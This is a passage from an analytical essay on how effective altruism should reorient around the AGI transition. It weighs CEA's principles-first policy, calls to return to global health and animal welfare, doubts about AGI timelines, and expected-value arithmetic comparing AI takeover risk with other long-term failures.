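If EA carries too much baggage and AI safety is too narrow, the obvious alternative is a new movement devoted to a good AGI transition. Koehler sees a case for one that is openly moral and willing to change its plans. But she thinks building it would take a long time, probably fail, and perhaps leave everybody more confused, while EA is already close to what she would want. She compared EA with some existing communities and found none better suited to the task. MacAskill thinks nobody designing a movement for these problems from scratch would come up with EA, but that it is the closest thing available and more likely to adapt than a new movement is to succeed.

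A reader of Koehler's memo added that a new movement would probably be worse because of regression to the mean. EA's first members were unusual and partly lucky, so a second attempt would likely be closer to average. Time is the bigger obstacle. Five years after Giving What We Can began, the first survey of effective altruists found only 813 members. A movement that began in 2025 and grew at the same pace would be about that size in 2030. It might grow faster, since AI is now in the news every day and donors have more money, but it would also have to draw many of its first writers and organizers from EA. Zabel was unsure about such projects for a similar reason. A forum is useful mainly because other people use it, so two competing forums may each be worse than one.

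A new movement could avoid EA's utilitarian habits, which put off some people who work on the AGI transition. One commenter on MacAskill's memo warned that these habits can distort how people understand problems such as gradual disempowerment, which concern institutions and cultures more than individuals. It may be quicker to bring the missing questions into AI safety itself. Koehler calls this a reasonable strategy, and MacAskill wants AI safety groups to discuss the wider agenda anyway. People who would like EA to fade could support this too, because it would keep the useful part of the movement without the name.

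### Reardon's attempt to revive EA

Reardon thinks EA declined mostly because effective altruists were too ashamed after FTX collapsed to answer their critics. In his view, building a professional AI field had been a sensible experiment, but after the collapse it became the only refuge, and nearly everyone moved into it. He predicts that EA will recover within a few years, because the best people still believe in it and the founders of Anthropic have promised to give away most of their wealth. He admits that the mood reminds him of 2022, including the fear of a bubble.

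His main evidence is that the people he most admires usually say they wanted to do good, read Singer or the early 80,000 Hours articles, and learned to judge such questions for themselves. But for years EA was one of the few ways into AI safety, so most people with long careers there would have come through it whether or not it made them better at the job. The next generation, many of whom never met an effective altruist, will allow a fairer comparison.

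Reardon, a former lawyer and 80,000 Hours adviser, has since founded the Network for EA Support and Training, or Nest, with Sarah Bluhm, who had worked on university groups at the Centre for Effective Altruism. He plans to focus on about seven North American universities, train student organizers in about 200 concepts, and offer grants of up to $20,000 for a group's expenses. He wants students to form their own views about which problems matter, and says he isn't trying to fill jobs at particular organizations. In *Opening a Soul-Saving Shop* he counts it as a wild success if 2% of a campus takes part meaningfully, or 400 people at a university of 20,000.

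He judges the project partly by whether students teach him something or argue with him well. This test avoids rewarding groups for sending everyone to the same few employers, but it makes failure hard to detect, because someone who enjoys arguments will usually find good ones. He does say he will have failed if very few participants go on to ambitious and useful work. It would help if he said in advance how many would be enough.

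EA has not been shrinking everywhere. CEA's *Building sustainable momentum* sets out plans for continued growth in 2026, and EA Netherlands reports that 87 people finished its introductory course in 2025, up from 36 the year before. But Jentzen (2026) tells local organizers in *New* that CEA is giving many of them less non-financial support. Growth is also weak evidence against the view that EA is a legacy, since a movement can gain members after the work it was needed for has moved elsewhere.

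A reader of Reardon's post argued that it is hard to run a course for potential members when half of them think AI is clearly the biggest thing happening and the other half think it is overhyped. Reardon answered that people should come to EA to form their view of the world by comparing different perspectives. He conceded that people who have already specialized, in global health for instance, usually learn more at their own field's conferences. He now sees EA as mainly a place to choose what to work on, and then to stay informed and motivated. Someone who is sure that students should work on AI would still skip the choosing and send them straight to a safety fellowship.

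## The case for a movement defined by principles, not causes

Reardon's idea of EA as a place to choose what to work on is close to the official policy of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). *Principles- and cause-first movement building*, a topic page on the EA Forum, describes the two options CEA had. Principles-first organizers teach EA's core ideas and welcome people with different priorities, while cause-first organizers recruit for the causes they think most important, such as AI safety.

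CEA might well have become cause-first. In his 2024 talk *Three journeys for effective altruism*, Zachary Robinson said that the committee that hired him as chief executive had been open to someone who focused only on AI. He chose a principles-first approach instead and published the policy in August 2024. CEA's strategy for 2025 and 2026, *Stewardship*, repeats the commitment and rules out "becoming an AI org".

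### Four principles and the reasons for them

In the August post, Robinson writes that EA is "bigger than any one cause area", so it is not the same thing as AI safety, longtermism or effective giving. He names four core principles:

- Scope sensitivity: saving a thousand lives is a lot more important than saving ten.
- Scout mindset: people should try to find out what is true instead of defending their own ideas.
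- Impartiality: people should help those who need it most, without favouring those who are nearby or similar to themselves.
- Recognition of tradeoffs: time and money are limited, so people have to set priorities.

Arepo doubted that this list would help anyone predict what CEA would do, arguing that everybody recognizes tradeoffs in some sense and that scope sensitivity seemed to be part of impartiality. Robinson replied that an animal sanctuary can be impartial between species without asking how much good it does for its size. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't help with prediction, because two people can accept all four principles and still disagree about whether to prioritize malaria or AI.

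Robinson thinks this openness is valuable. Many people want to know how to do more good with their careers or donations, and he worries that a campaign for a single cause would never reach them. In his talk he cited a survey by the research organization Rethink Priorities, in which 73% of respondents said EA's ideas had mattered more than any specific cause in getting them involved. The survey provides little evidence about people who were put off by the ideas, since they never joined.

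He was one of the people who were not drawn to a single cause. A friend spent years trying to interest him in AI safety, which he saw as a delusion of privileged "tech bros" in the Bay Area. He then took a job at Open Philanthropy, where he worked on global health and farm animals. Many hours of talking with people who shared his values but disagreed with him about causes changed his mind about AI. They were often vegans who gave 10% of their income to the global poor.

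He also argues that a movement built on principles can adapt. In a 2019 survey, 42% of respondents had changed their main cause since joining EA. Robinson expects that a community devoted purely to making AI safe would be much worse at dealing with digital sentience or with governing the world after AGI. MacAskill wants to add problems like these, so the argument for principles is partly an argument for his agenda.

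People from different causes can also trade practical advice. Robinson says that AI safety advocates have asked animal-welfare campaigners how to get companies to adopt voluntary safety rules. One effective altruist familiar with AI safety and biosecurity says that people in those fields can forget how strong the case for their work must be unless they keep comparing it with charities that distribute bednets, where the evidence is much clearer.

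Robinson lists several drawbacks of the policy. A scandal in AI safety can damage animal activists who had nothing to do with it, and people who concentrate on one field build more expertise and better contacts there. In *Four goals for EA community building* (2025), a Cambridge organizer writes that teaching principles can be boring compared with AI safety work but is still important.

Robinson thinks that somebody should promote principles and that CEA is well placed to do it, but he does not think this is clearly better than building a particular field. Someone could agree with him and still want most of the movement's money and people to go to AI.

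### How CEA chooses between causes

CEA can't entirely avoid choosing between causes, because it has to decide who speaks at its conferences and what newcomers read. In 2023, 33% of main-stage content at EA Global, its main conference series, covered subjects that cut across causes, such as career skills. Of the remaining content, 64% was about existential risk, 21% about global health and development, and 15% about animal welfare.

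The introductory course is more balanced. When Robinson wrote, its first three weeks used examples from global health and animal welfare. The next three covered longtermism, the risks from AI and the idea that this century could be the most important in history. The final weeks dealt with thinking for oneself, less common causes and putting the ideas into practice.

Robinson expects AI safety to keep getting the most attention, though he sometimes worries that this can go too far. In his talk he said that global health, animal welfare and biosecurity should keep "a meaningful stake". He is candid about what produces this mix:

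- Staff make constant judgment calls, and in an informal 2023 survey they chose reducing existential risk most often as a priority.
- Most of CEA's money came from the Open Philanthropy team concerned with global catastrophic risks. Robinson thought it would probably be wrong to spend that money on a conference purely about animal welfare.
- CEA has historically deferred to some extent to people who have thought a lot about comparing causes, because it has no deep expertise of its own.

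He warns that this deference could become circular. If a survey of leaders favours existential risk, CEA may invite more people who work on it to the next leaders' meeting, and the next survey will then favour it even more. He also rejects copying the whole community's priorities, because some members have thought about the question much more than others and because CEA exists to improve the world rather than to satisfy the community.

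One commenter compared CEA to a centre for medical studies that gets about 80% of its money from people interested only in cardiology. Such a centre could reasonably hire cardiologists and hold a conference on the heart, but its name shouldn't suggest a balanced view of medicine. The comparison ignores the possibility that heart disease is the most important subject. Even then, students would want to know whether the centre had reached that conclusion itself or adopted it from its donors.

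Robinson wanted CEA's funding to become more diverse. In 2025 CEA merged with EA Funds, which makes grants in several causes, and it now plans to raise much more money through EA Funds. That money will go mainly to other people's projects, so by itself it will do little to free CEA from its main funder's priorities.

### Whether "principles-first" is a cover for the old causes

MacAskill strongly agrees with putting principles first, but in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* he complains that people can use the phrase as cover for promoting the same causes as before. Following the principles should mean changing priorities when the world changes, and he thinks the world has changed a great deal.

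A reader asked MacAskill for a prominent example, but the memo offers only an impression from conversations and online discussions. Another reader had also felt that people sometimes treat "principles-first" as if it meant the classic causes. CEA is a poor example of that, since global health and animal welfare together got about 24% of its main-stage programme in 2023, a little over half as much as existential risk. But MacAskill's complaint is about the whole familiar list, which includes AI safety and pandemics, so it could also apply to an organization that gave most of its stage to AI safety and never mentioned AI welfare.

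MacAskill compares a good principles-first movement to Y Combinator, which invests in new companies. Y Combinator is neutral between industries because it backs whichever firms it expects to make the most money. Yet something like 90% of its recent companies work on AI. (The only direct source he found gave a figure of "over 50%" for a group in early 2024.) So an organization can be neutral about causes and still put most of its resources into one of them.

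The comparison with Y Combinator shows that neutrality doesn't require balance, but it is less helpful for telling a good bet from a fashionable one. Y Combinator eventually finds out which companies made money, whereas CEA may never learn whether a talk on AI character did more good than one on malaria. CEA also wants people from every major cause to keep coming and to learn from one another, while Y Combinator doesn't need a founder who sells software to dentists to feel at home among AI companies.

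A reader of the memo argued that principles go better with a wide range of causes, because the range shows newcomers how flexible the principles are and how much room they leave for disagreement. The reader would be concerned if more than 50–60% of the discussion were about AI, a threshold close to the figure of about 50% that MacAskill suggests for online debate.

They differ more about why breadth matters. If the evidence clearly favoured one cause, keeping the others on the programme just to look open-minded would break the principle of following the truth. A better reason for breadth is that people who disagree about the evidence can catch each other's mistakes. This works only if the minority is large enough to be heard and CEA is willing to act on what the minority says.

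### What neutrality recommends when the evidence points one way

The four principles don't say which cause is best, but together with estimates of how much each cause matters they give quite definite advice. Suppose, in line with 80,000 Hours' rule of thumb about neglectedness, that the good done in each cause grows with the logarithm of what people spend on it. The total is then

w₁ ln x₁ + w₂ ln x₂ + …

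where x is the spending on a cause and w is its importance. The total is highest when each cause's share of the spending equals its share of the total importance. If AI has a weight of 10 and three other causes have a weight of 1 each, AI should get 10 ÷ 13, or about 77%, and the others about 8% each.

Uncertainty brings the share down. If there is only a 50% chance that AI's weight is 10, and otherwise it is 1 like the rest, its expected weight is 5.5 and its share about 65%. If new evidence then raises that chance to 90%, neutrality implies that the share should rise to about 75%. Neutrality also doesn't guarantee the other causes a meaningful share. If AI mattered a hundred times as much as each of them, they would get about 1% each, and any larger share would need another justification, such as keeping enough people around who might notice a mistake.

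These shares cover everyone's spending, which makes it hard to judge CEA from the outside. Suppose effective altruists have 100 units to spend and AI has a weight of 10. If nobody else is spending, they should put 77 units into AI. If governments and companies are spending 60 units on it, effective altruists should put in only about 63. So the movement could be right to reduce AI's share even as AI becomes more important, and neither a rising share nor a steady one proves that CEA is following the evidence.

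A better sign would be CEA saying in advance what finding would change the mix, and publishing its reasons when it made the change. It would be more convincing still if the change went against the wishes of its staff or main funder. The most visible recent change does not meet that standard. In 2024 CEA gave its Bay Area conference a theme of global catastrophic risks, explaining that its funder cared about them, that it wanted to experiment with cause-specific events, and that the theme suited the people who usually came. These may be sensible reasons for planning a conference, but none of them is new evidence about which problem matters most. The 2025 event had no such theme.

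### The 2026 criticism of CEA's stewardship

In 2026 a former manager at the EA Infrastructure Fund, one of the funds CEA had taken over, argued that CEA wasn't following its own policy of principles-first stewardship. The critic, who supports that policy and worked on CEA's groups team from 2016 to 2021, objected to CEA's emphasis on growth. The critic argued that because the movement measures growth by people's progress through a funnel towards careers that organizers already regard as high-impact, it no longer treats "How can I do the most good?" as an open question.

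The critic's best evidence is their experience running CEA's grants for local groups between 2018 and 2021, when they judged groups mainly by examples of members who had gone on to potentially high-impact jobs. Organizers who also gave career advice therefore had a reason to steer people towards jobs CEA would recognize. The critic compares them to a university careers adviser who keeps the job only if students enter particular professions, but admits not knowing how much harm this incentive did. People who share EA's principles but doubt its usual conclusions may also drift away, which would make the conclusions look more widely accepted than they are.

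This is a more specific version of MacAskill's charge. A funding rule can keep the old causes in place even when everyone is sincere about open inquiry. Part of the problem may remain. Robinson said in 2024 that CEA judges its events mainly by measures such as how many people make positive career changes, and somebody has to decide which changes count as positive. A student who thinks hard and then leaves AI safety for global health is a success for the principles, but may not be counted as one.

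The critic also objects to CEA's aim of "honest and positive" messaging about EA, since some true and important things about the movement are not positive. The critic thinks FTX damaged trust in EA as well as its brand, partly because leading effective altruists had supported and celebrated Bankman-Fried. On this view, better communications matter less than governance, transparency and honest discussion.

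CEA had already argued that growth matters because people do good when they put EA's principles into practice through their careers and donations, and because growth shows the wider world that EA is worth listening to. It also says that it held back programmes it judged unready, and it assesses conference applicants partly on how well they understand the principles, whatever cause they work on. These practices deal with the worry that growth lowers standards, but not with the worry about what organizers get rewarded for.

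One long-standing effective altruist replied that the movement isn't dying, because experienced members who post less and skip local meetings still work on important problems, give money and argue about how to do the most good. The same person agreed that EA feels less like an open question than it used to, but thought this reasonable because people who expect AGI soon have less time to explore. That may be right for someone who has already weighed the alternatives, but a student new to EA hasn't done that yet.

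CEA plans more ambitious growth targets from 2027, focused on people in the later stages of its funnel because their numbers best reflect the good already done. The critic thinks targets for career changes distort a community's thinking more than targets for attendance do. The plan could therefore add to the pressure on organizers, unless CEA also gives them credit when someone thinks carefully and chooses an unexpected cause.

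## The case for returning to global health and animal welfare

Some people would like the whole effective altruism movement to return to global health, the work it began with. Nobody seems to have set out this view in full, so the best case for it combines arguments from several people, some of whom support only part of it.

### Results that people can check

In *The sad decline of effective altruism*, one of the first people to take the 10% pledge recalls that the early movement rested on Peter Singer's case for a duty to help the very poor, and on the idea that choosing the right charity matters as much as choosing to give at all. The essayist thinks the movement has since drifted towards stranger ideas and lower standards of evidence, and that GiveWell is perhaps the only EA organization that hasn't declined.

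At GiveWell's estimate of about $5,500 per life, a donor who gives $55,000 for bednets can expect to save about ten children. If new trials find that nets work less well than expected, GiveWell can revise the estimate and recommend something else. A donor to AI safety has no comparable estimate. If nothing terrible has happened by 2032, either safety work prevented a disaster or there was never going to be one, and outside observers won't be able to tell which. Yarrow Bouchard, who commented on MacAskill's memo and doubts that AGI is near, expects some people to claim in that case that they "successfully averted the crisis".

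This is a good reason to worry about mistakes that nobody will notice, but it doesn't show that the measurable problem is the bigger one. Effective altruists were also still arguing about what to measure in the replies to Nick Laing's EA Forum post about global health and development (GHD), *GHD discussion here is slowly dying* (2026). The usual unit is the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), which combines years lost to early death with years lived in poor health, but some effective altruists would rather measure people's wellbeing directly.

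Another commenter on the memo objected that scientists agree much less about AI safety than about climate change, so ordinary members have to rely on the brilliance of leaders whose success they can't assess. The commenter compared this to Marxism, where everything depended on the learning of a few distinguished scholars. *The sad decline of effective altruism* gives longtermism as an example. According to the essayist, MacAskill's earlier Forethought Foundation spent millions on longtermism and closed in 2024 without finding one new and promising project, but effective altruists still followed him to AGI preparedness.

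The essayist goes too far in calling AGI preparedness mostly AI safety under a new name, since alignment alone wouldn't prevent a coup. The essayist also asks why a friendly AI couldn't write space law for us. MacAskill answers that some deals are possible only in advance, but a member of the movement who can't judge that claim has to take it on trust.

Most members don't check the evidence on bednets either. Arepo, replying to Laing, said that global health relies so heavily on evidence that amateurs find it hard to discuss, and that he had little to add about what works. Laing thought an alert reader could work most of it out, and found technical discussions of AI harder. More importantly, an outsider who doubts GiveWell's figure for bednets can run a trial, which isn't possible for a space treaty.

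### Doing good without new ideas

Laing, who has lived in northern Uganda, also replied to MacAskill's memo. He liked its vision and agreed that effective altruism could do more about the AGI transition. But he rejected the suggestion that a movement short of new ideas must be in trouble. He wrote that ideas come in waves, and that people carry out the old ones in the quiet periods.

Laing listed many recent successes. GiveWell had raised $310 million in a year from donors other than Open Philanthropy, its most ever. Campaigners had made impressive progress against factory farming. Many charities started through the Charity Entrepreneurship programme now had budgets in the millions and growing support from outside the movement. He also included an 80,000 Hours video about AI with seven million views, so he was defending people who get things done in every cause, including AI.

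He was wary of urging experienced people to move on to the next thing too quickly. Suppose someone in malaria control does 10 units of good a year and could do 15 in a new AI field, but only after three years of learning in which they achieve nothing. Over five years they would do 50 units if they stayed and 30 if they moved, and moving would do more good overall only after nine years. To break even in five, they would have to do 25 units a year once trained. Since MacAskill plans to reassess his agenda in about five years, the agenda suits newcomers much better than people who are already good at something else.

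MacAskill replied that the movement could stop looking for new ideas if it had already found the best causes, divided its people correctly among them and lived in an unchanging world. He expects more change in the next two decades than in the last couple of centuries, so he would be very surprised if the old priorities were still right. He said effective altruists should ask whether they are doing the most good, not just a lot of good. He thinks other movements have got stuck, such as environmentalists who oppose nuclear power.

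Laing's list is good evidence that the movement shouldn't abandon what it already does well, but it offers little evidence about where the next person or dollar should go, which was MacAskill's question. MacAskill's answer depends heavily on AGI arriving fairly soon.

### What effective altruists want for animals

In January 2026, a fundraiser for animal charities compared what effective altruists say they want with what they fund. The comparison used a 2024 survey of the movement's leaders, a 2023 survey of the wider community, and a record of EA grants updated with figures from Coefficient Giving and another large funder. The people surveyed thought, on average, that animal advocacy should get about 18% to 24% of the movement's resources, but it was getting about 7% of the money.

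The shortfall in people was smaller than the shortfall in money. In a 2024 survey of people doing EA work, 115 worked on animal welfare, 119 on global health and 266 on AI risk. Respondents could name several fields, and animal welfare made up about 12% of answers.

Coefficient Giving, which supplies about two-thirds of the money, gave 9% to farm animals in 2025, compared with 7% overall. The low overall share therefore comes from the other funders, who must have given only about 3%.

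Much of that remaining third comes from people who give through GiveWell and have probably never answered an EA survey. One commenter estimated that GiveWell directs three or four times as much money from these donors as the whole movement spends on animals. Excluding their money raises the animals' share only to 9% or 10%, so about half the gap or more remains.

Another commenter suggested that animals are many people's second choice. Suppose ten donors all think AI should get 50% of the money, animals 30% and global health 20%, and each gives everything to their top choice. Animals then get nothing, though every donor wanted them to get 30%. This seems the most plausible explanation for individual donors, who could fix the problem by splitting their donations.

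The fundraiser's figures don't support returning to global health and animal welfare as a group. Animal welfare and AI risk both received less than respondents wanted, while global health received more than twice its preferred share. Following the surveys would mean moving money from global health to animals and AI. Even then, animals would receive about a fifth of the total.

It is also debatable whether donors should follow a survey. One reader argued that money should go where the people with the best judgment about causes would send it, and that many effective altruists haven't thought very hard about the question. The fundraiser agreed but wasn't sure that the people who now decide have better judgment. Large donors have their own tastes, and some causes attract money more easily. The fundraiser, whose job is to raise money for animals, admitted to being almost certainly biased.

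### The decline of discussion about global health

Laing's post, published two months later, was about attention instead of money. He used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to pull data from the EA Forum. The share of posts about global health had stayed at about one in 20, but the average number of comments on each had fallen from more than six when he joined in December 2022 to about two. The Forum's editors had picked out only two posts on the subject in the past year, though Laing thought they might have missed a few good ones.

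Vasco Grilo, another effective altruist, found a drop in Laing's graph from about nine comments in early 2021 to two, or 78%. Over the same period, readers' total hours on the Forum and the number of posts rose slightly. He concluded that comments had probably not fallen much across the whole site, which would mean that global health lost its audience while other subjects kept theirs. But he inferred this from reading time and didn't count the comments on other posts.

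Laing suspected that AI had drawn people away, along with Substack and the growing number of lively posts about animals. Others told him that the conversation had moved into organizations. Rethink Priorities, a research group, said it still regularly produces global health reports but doesn't publish many of them. Arepo thought Coefficient Giving had largely lost interest, until an employee pointed out that $400 million of the more than $1 billion it gave in 2025 went to global health and wellbeing. Funders are still spending large sums, so Laing has a point that effective altruists should discuss in public how that money is spent.

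Laing also argues that global health brings people into the movement. He guesses that 10% to 20% of effective altruists put more time or money into global health than into anything else. He warns that if newcomers find a site with little about helping people now, fewer of them may go on to work on animals and AI too. Someone who cares only about AI could accept this argument. Laing doesn't ask for a full return, and says it wouldn't be a disaster if the Forum's global health discussion died out.

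### Doubt that AGI is near

Bouchard's argument is the most radical, because if it is right, the movement has hardly any AGI transition to reorient around. In October 2025 Bouchard put the chance of AGI within seven years at well under 0.1%, lower than the chance that Jill Stein would win the 2028 US presidential election for the Green Party. To count as AGI for Bouchard, a system must learn from as few examples as a person does, be as reliable, and cope as well with completely new problems.

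Bouchard argued that test scores overstate what AI models can do, because designers choose tasks that models can nearly do and that software can grade. Bouchard considered real work a better test, and the models had done badly at it. In one study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, programmers took 19% longer when they used an AI assistant. Bouchard also thought that making models bigger was bringing smaller gains, and that AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, wouldn't improve much over the next few years. Bouchard noted that about three-quarters of AI experts don't think scaling up language models will produce AGI.

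If all this is right, effective altruists are diverting money from the charities GiveWell recommends to prepare for an AGI transition that isn't coming. Bouchard added that a collapse in AI investment could hurt the movement's reputation even more than FTX did.

Another commenter answered by citing ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles meant to be hard for AI. The best score had risen from under 10% at the start of 2025 to 29% by October. Bouchard replied that the ARC tests measure progress towards AGI, so even a score of 95% wouldn't mean AGI had arrived.

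A year later, the claim that progress was running out looks wrong. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the best AI score on the next test in the series was about 0.5% when it came out in March, while people could solve all of it. In September, the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that OpenAI's new model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that included features OpenAI had designed to help the model manage what it has seen.

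These scores are hard to reconcile with the view that AI only repeats what it has memorized. But they don't show that a system can do a job reliably for months. The gap between the two scores also shows how much a result can depend on the software around a model. The foundation doesn't claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI, so Bouchard was right about what the tests measure.

The prediction about agents has done worse. METR estimates the length of the tasks an AI model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Its estimate for GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model when Bouchard wrote, was roughly three hours. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR's estimate for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is at least 16 hours, about the most its tasks can measure. But these are mostly software tasks, and a system that fails half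 the time falls far short of Bouchard's standard of reliability.

The premise about real work has partly held. In *The state of AI in 2026*, the consultancy McKinsey reports that only 37% of companies see any effect of AI on their operating profit, and that this share has hardly changed in a year. But this may partly be because companies are slow to reorganize around new tools, and it is weaker evidence of what the next generation of models will be able to do.

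Forecasts also give reason to doubt that AGI will arrive soon. Bouchard cited a 2022 survey in which superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events, gave AGI a 1% chance by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2081. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports median dates of 2047 for superforecasters and 2050 for experts, assuming that AGI arrives before 2100. The two surveys asked different questions, but the later medians are still decades away. So it is reasonable to think that AGI probably won't arrive by 2032, but much less reasonable to put the chance below 0.1%, since even the 2022 superforecasters gave a 1% chance by 2030.

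How much the movement should spend on AI depends heavily on how likely it is that AGI is near. In the earlier example of four causes, suppose AI matters ten times as much as each of the others if AGI is near, and the same otherwise. AI's best share of total spending is then about 65% if the chance that AGI is near is 50%, and about 39% if the chance is 10%. At 0.1%, it is about 25%, the same as each other cause's share. Ordinary doubt about AGI is therefore a reason to spend less on AI and more on the classic causes. Only someone as sure as Bouchard that AGI isn't near would have reason to give AI no more than the other causes.

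### Bringing AI into the classic causes

Some effective altruists would keep the classic causes but change how the movement thinks about them. MacAskill partly agrees. He thinks it is a mistake to treat AI only as a cause, because predictions about AI also affect almost everything people might care about. Someone who cares most about poverty could ask how to make the AGI transition help the poorest people as much as possible. Laing lists AI's effect on global health among the subjects effective altruists have barely begun to discuss.

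The EA Forum tried this approach with animals. Its organizers asked readers for debate topics in January 2026, held a vote, and in late March ran an AGI & Animals Debate Week with a discussion thread and a two-hour symposium. Laing complained that the administrators hadn't allowed a debate about democracy. The main thread drew 85 comments, compared with 380 for a debate between animal welfare and global health in October 2024. One thread is a poor measure of interest, but effective altruists still seem willing to debate the old causes when somebody organizes a discussion.

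An essay on the Forum explains why AGI could matter so much to animals. A few companies or governments might control it and keep it from everyone else. They might use it to make money, gain power, spread a religion, or end the suffering of all sentient beings, and animals would fare very differently in each case. So a transition that went well for people could still leave factory farming in place or make it cheaper. Animal advocates therefore have a reason to care who controls AI and what values it has, even if they have no interest in AI itself.

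However, superintelligence might change the world so much that nothing advocates do now would affect animals afterwards. This objection is weaker for the years before superintelligence, when companies are still deciding how their models should talk about animals and governments are still writing the rules for farms. It fails if Bouchard is right, since ordinary campaigns would then keep mattering for decades.

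People who stay in their field and learn about AI keep their experience, so they avoid most of the loss the malaria worker would face by switching. They also stay in contact with the rest of the movement. One animal campaigner reported that taking part in EA improves their organization's activists and campaigns, and that ideas from other causes seem to help. The campaigner thought that separating animal advocacy from EA would, on balance, harm the animal movement, even if the movement kept its largest funder.

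## How much depends on problems other than AI takeover

Effective altruists who agree that AGI is coming can still disagree about how much of the future's value depends on preventing a takeover. Most of that disagreement comes down to two numbers. Let p be the chance that misaligned AI takes over. Let q be the share of the remaining value that people would lose through other failures, such as a permanent dictatorship or the mistreatment of digital minds. If a takeover leaves nothing of value, then the expected value of the future, as a fraction of the best one people could achieve, is

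(1 − p)(1 − q)

Someone who puts p at 90% and q at 50% thinks there is a 10% chance of avoiding a takeover, and expects the future to have half its potential value if we do. On those estimates, the expected value of the future is 5% of its potential.

### Two hurdles

MacAskill used those figures in the comments on *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* to represent a person who is very worried about takeover. He was replying to Toby Ord, who had imagined two hurdles, each of which humanity has a 90% chance of failing to clear. Humanity fails the first if an unaligned AI takes over, and the second if people keep control but squander most of the future's value. The table shows MacAskill's and Ord's cases, along with one in which takeover is unlikely.

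| Case | p | q | Value now | Takeover solved | Other failures solved | Both halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill's example | 90% | 50% | 5% | 50% | 10% | 41% |
| Ord's two hurdles | 90% | 90% | 1% | 10% | 10% | 30% |
| Low takeover risk | 10% | 90% | 9% | 10% | 90% | 52% |

Ord's case is the best argument for working on both problems at once. It has two hurdles, each with a 90% risk of failure. Eliminating one risk removes 90 percentage points. Halving both removes the same total, but makes the expected value of the future three times as high as eliminating one would. The order of the hurdles makes no difference.

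In MacAskill's example, reducing both risks has almost no advantage over taking the same number of percentage points off takeover risk alone. Halving both risks takes off 70 points, 45 from takeover and 25 from the rest, and makes the future worth 41%. Taking all 70 points off takeover would leave p at 20% and make the future worth 40%. MacAskill plausibly argues that halving both risks is probably easier than eliminating takeover risk, but his example gives someone worried about takeover little reason to divide their effort equally.

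These are also enormous changes, and effective altruists are unlikely to reduce either risk by even one percentage point. When changes are small, splitting effort between the two risks has almost no advantage in itself. In Ord's case, reducing each risk by one point raises the future's value from 1% to 1.21%, while reducing only one of them by two points raises it to 1.20%.

### Gains and costs per point

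Cutting p, the risk of takeover, by one percentage point adds (1 − q)/100 to the expected value, and cutting q, the risk of the other failures, by one point adds (1 − p)/100. Cutting either risk therefore adds more when the other is lower, so a one-point cut to the larger risk always adds more than a one-point cut to the smaller. In MacAskill's example, cutting takeover risk by a point adds five times as much as cutting the risk of the other failures by a point. In Ord's case the two cuts add the same amount, and in the low-risk case cutting the risk of the other failures adds nine times as much.

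Differences in cost can reverse which work does more good. Suppose that in MacAskill's example it costs $100 million to reduce p by a percentage point and $10 million to reduce q by a point. A donor with $100 million can then add half a percentage point to the future's value by working on takeover, or a full point by working on the other failures. In general, working on the other failures does more good per dollar when reducing p by a point costs more than (1 − q)/(1 − p) times as much as reducing q by a point. That threshold is five in MacAskill's example, one in Ord's, and one-ninth when takeover risk is low. Nobody knows the real costs, so two people with identical estimates of p and q can reasonably choose different work.

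Some groups give very high estimates of p. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people at a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 who answered both before and after, the median estimate afterwards was a 70% chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment. People who attended the event are not a random sample, and Soares co-wrote the book. But even if p is 70%, whether it is better to reduce p or q by a point depends on q. If q is 50%, reducing p is worth more, by a ratio of 0.5 to 0.3. If q is 90%, reducing q is worth three times as much as reducing p.

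The formula also leaves out the possibility that some takeovers are better than others. If a future run by misaligned AI is worth v on average, the expected value becomes (1 − p)(1 − q) + pv. For someone who puts p at 90%, raising v by one point adds 0.9 points, which is more than lowering either risk by one point adds in MacAskill's example. This is one reason MacAskill wants AI systems to have good values. But developers who have failed to make an AI obey them may also have failed to give it the values they wanted.

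### The argument that surviving is not enough

The memo's list of causes rests on a longer argument that MacAskill (2025) made two months earlier in *Better Futures*, a series of essays partly written with Moorhouse. MacAskill argues that most of the value at stake may lie in futures where humanity survives but falls far short of how good the future could be. He calls the chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century Surviving, or S, and the expected value of the future if that loss is avoided Flourishing, or F. These correspond only roughly to 1 − p and 1 − q, because S also covers disasters such as pandemics, and a takeover by AI with somewhat good values could count towards F.

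F is a fraction of the "best feasible future", which MacAskill defines as the future at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. Most people would picture utopia as a society like today's without its worst flaws and with plenty of what people now want. MacAskill thinks the improvement from today's world to that utopia might be very small compared with the further improvement needed to reach the best feasible future. A rich and peaceful society might still mistreat digital beings, misunderstand what makes a life go well, create too few happy lives or waste most of the resources in space. If it achieved 60% of the possible value on each of those four counts, and the losses multiplied, it would achieve only about 13% of the total.

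MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best, and that most people probably won't aim for it. A minority with the right values might still achieve a lot by trading with everyone else. For example, people who care mainly about life on Earth might ask for little in return for giving up distant galaxies to people who care what happens there. But these gains could be lost if someone threatened to create suffering unless others met their demands.

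MacAskill's published illustration sets the chance of survival at 80% and the value of the future if we survive, which he calls flourishing, at 10% of the best feasible. The future's expected value is therefore 8% of the best feasible. Eliminating every threat to survival would raise that to 10%, a gain of 2 points. Making every surviving future perfect would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Raising flourishing from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating all the risk to survival.

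The arithmetic is correct, but 36 is easy to misread. It compares solving the same proportion of each problem. A single percentage point off each gives a ratio of only 8, because there are 90 points of flourishing to gain and only 20 of survival. In the terms used earlier, the ratio of 36 is

q(1 − p) ÷ p(1 − q)

The ratio is very sensitive to the inputs. It is 361 with survival at 95% and flourishing at 5%, 9,801 at 99% and 1%, and about 1.9 at 65% and 50%. MacAskill's best guess is on the order of 100. Someone with the estimates from his reply to Ord, a 90% takeover risk and a 50% loss afterwards, would get one-ninth, which makes takeover by far the bigger problem.

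### Whether the other losses are large

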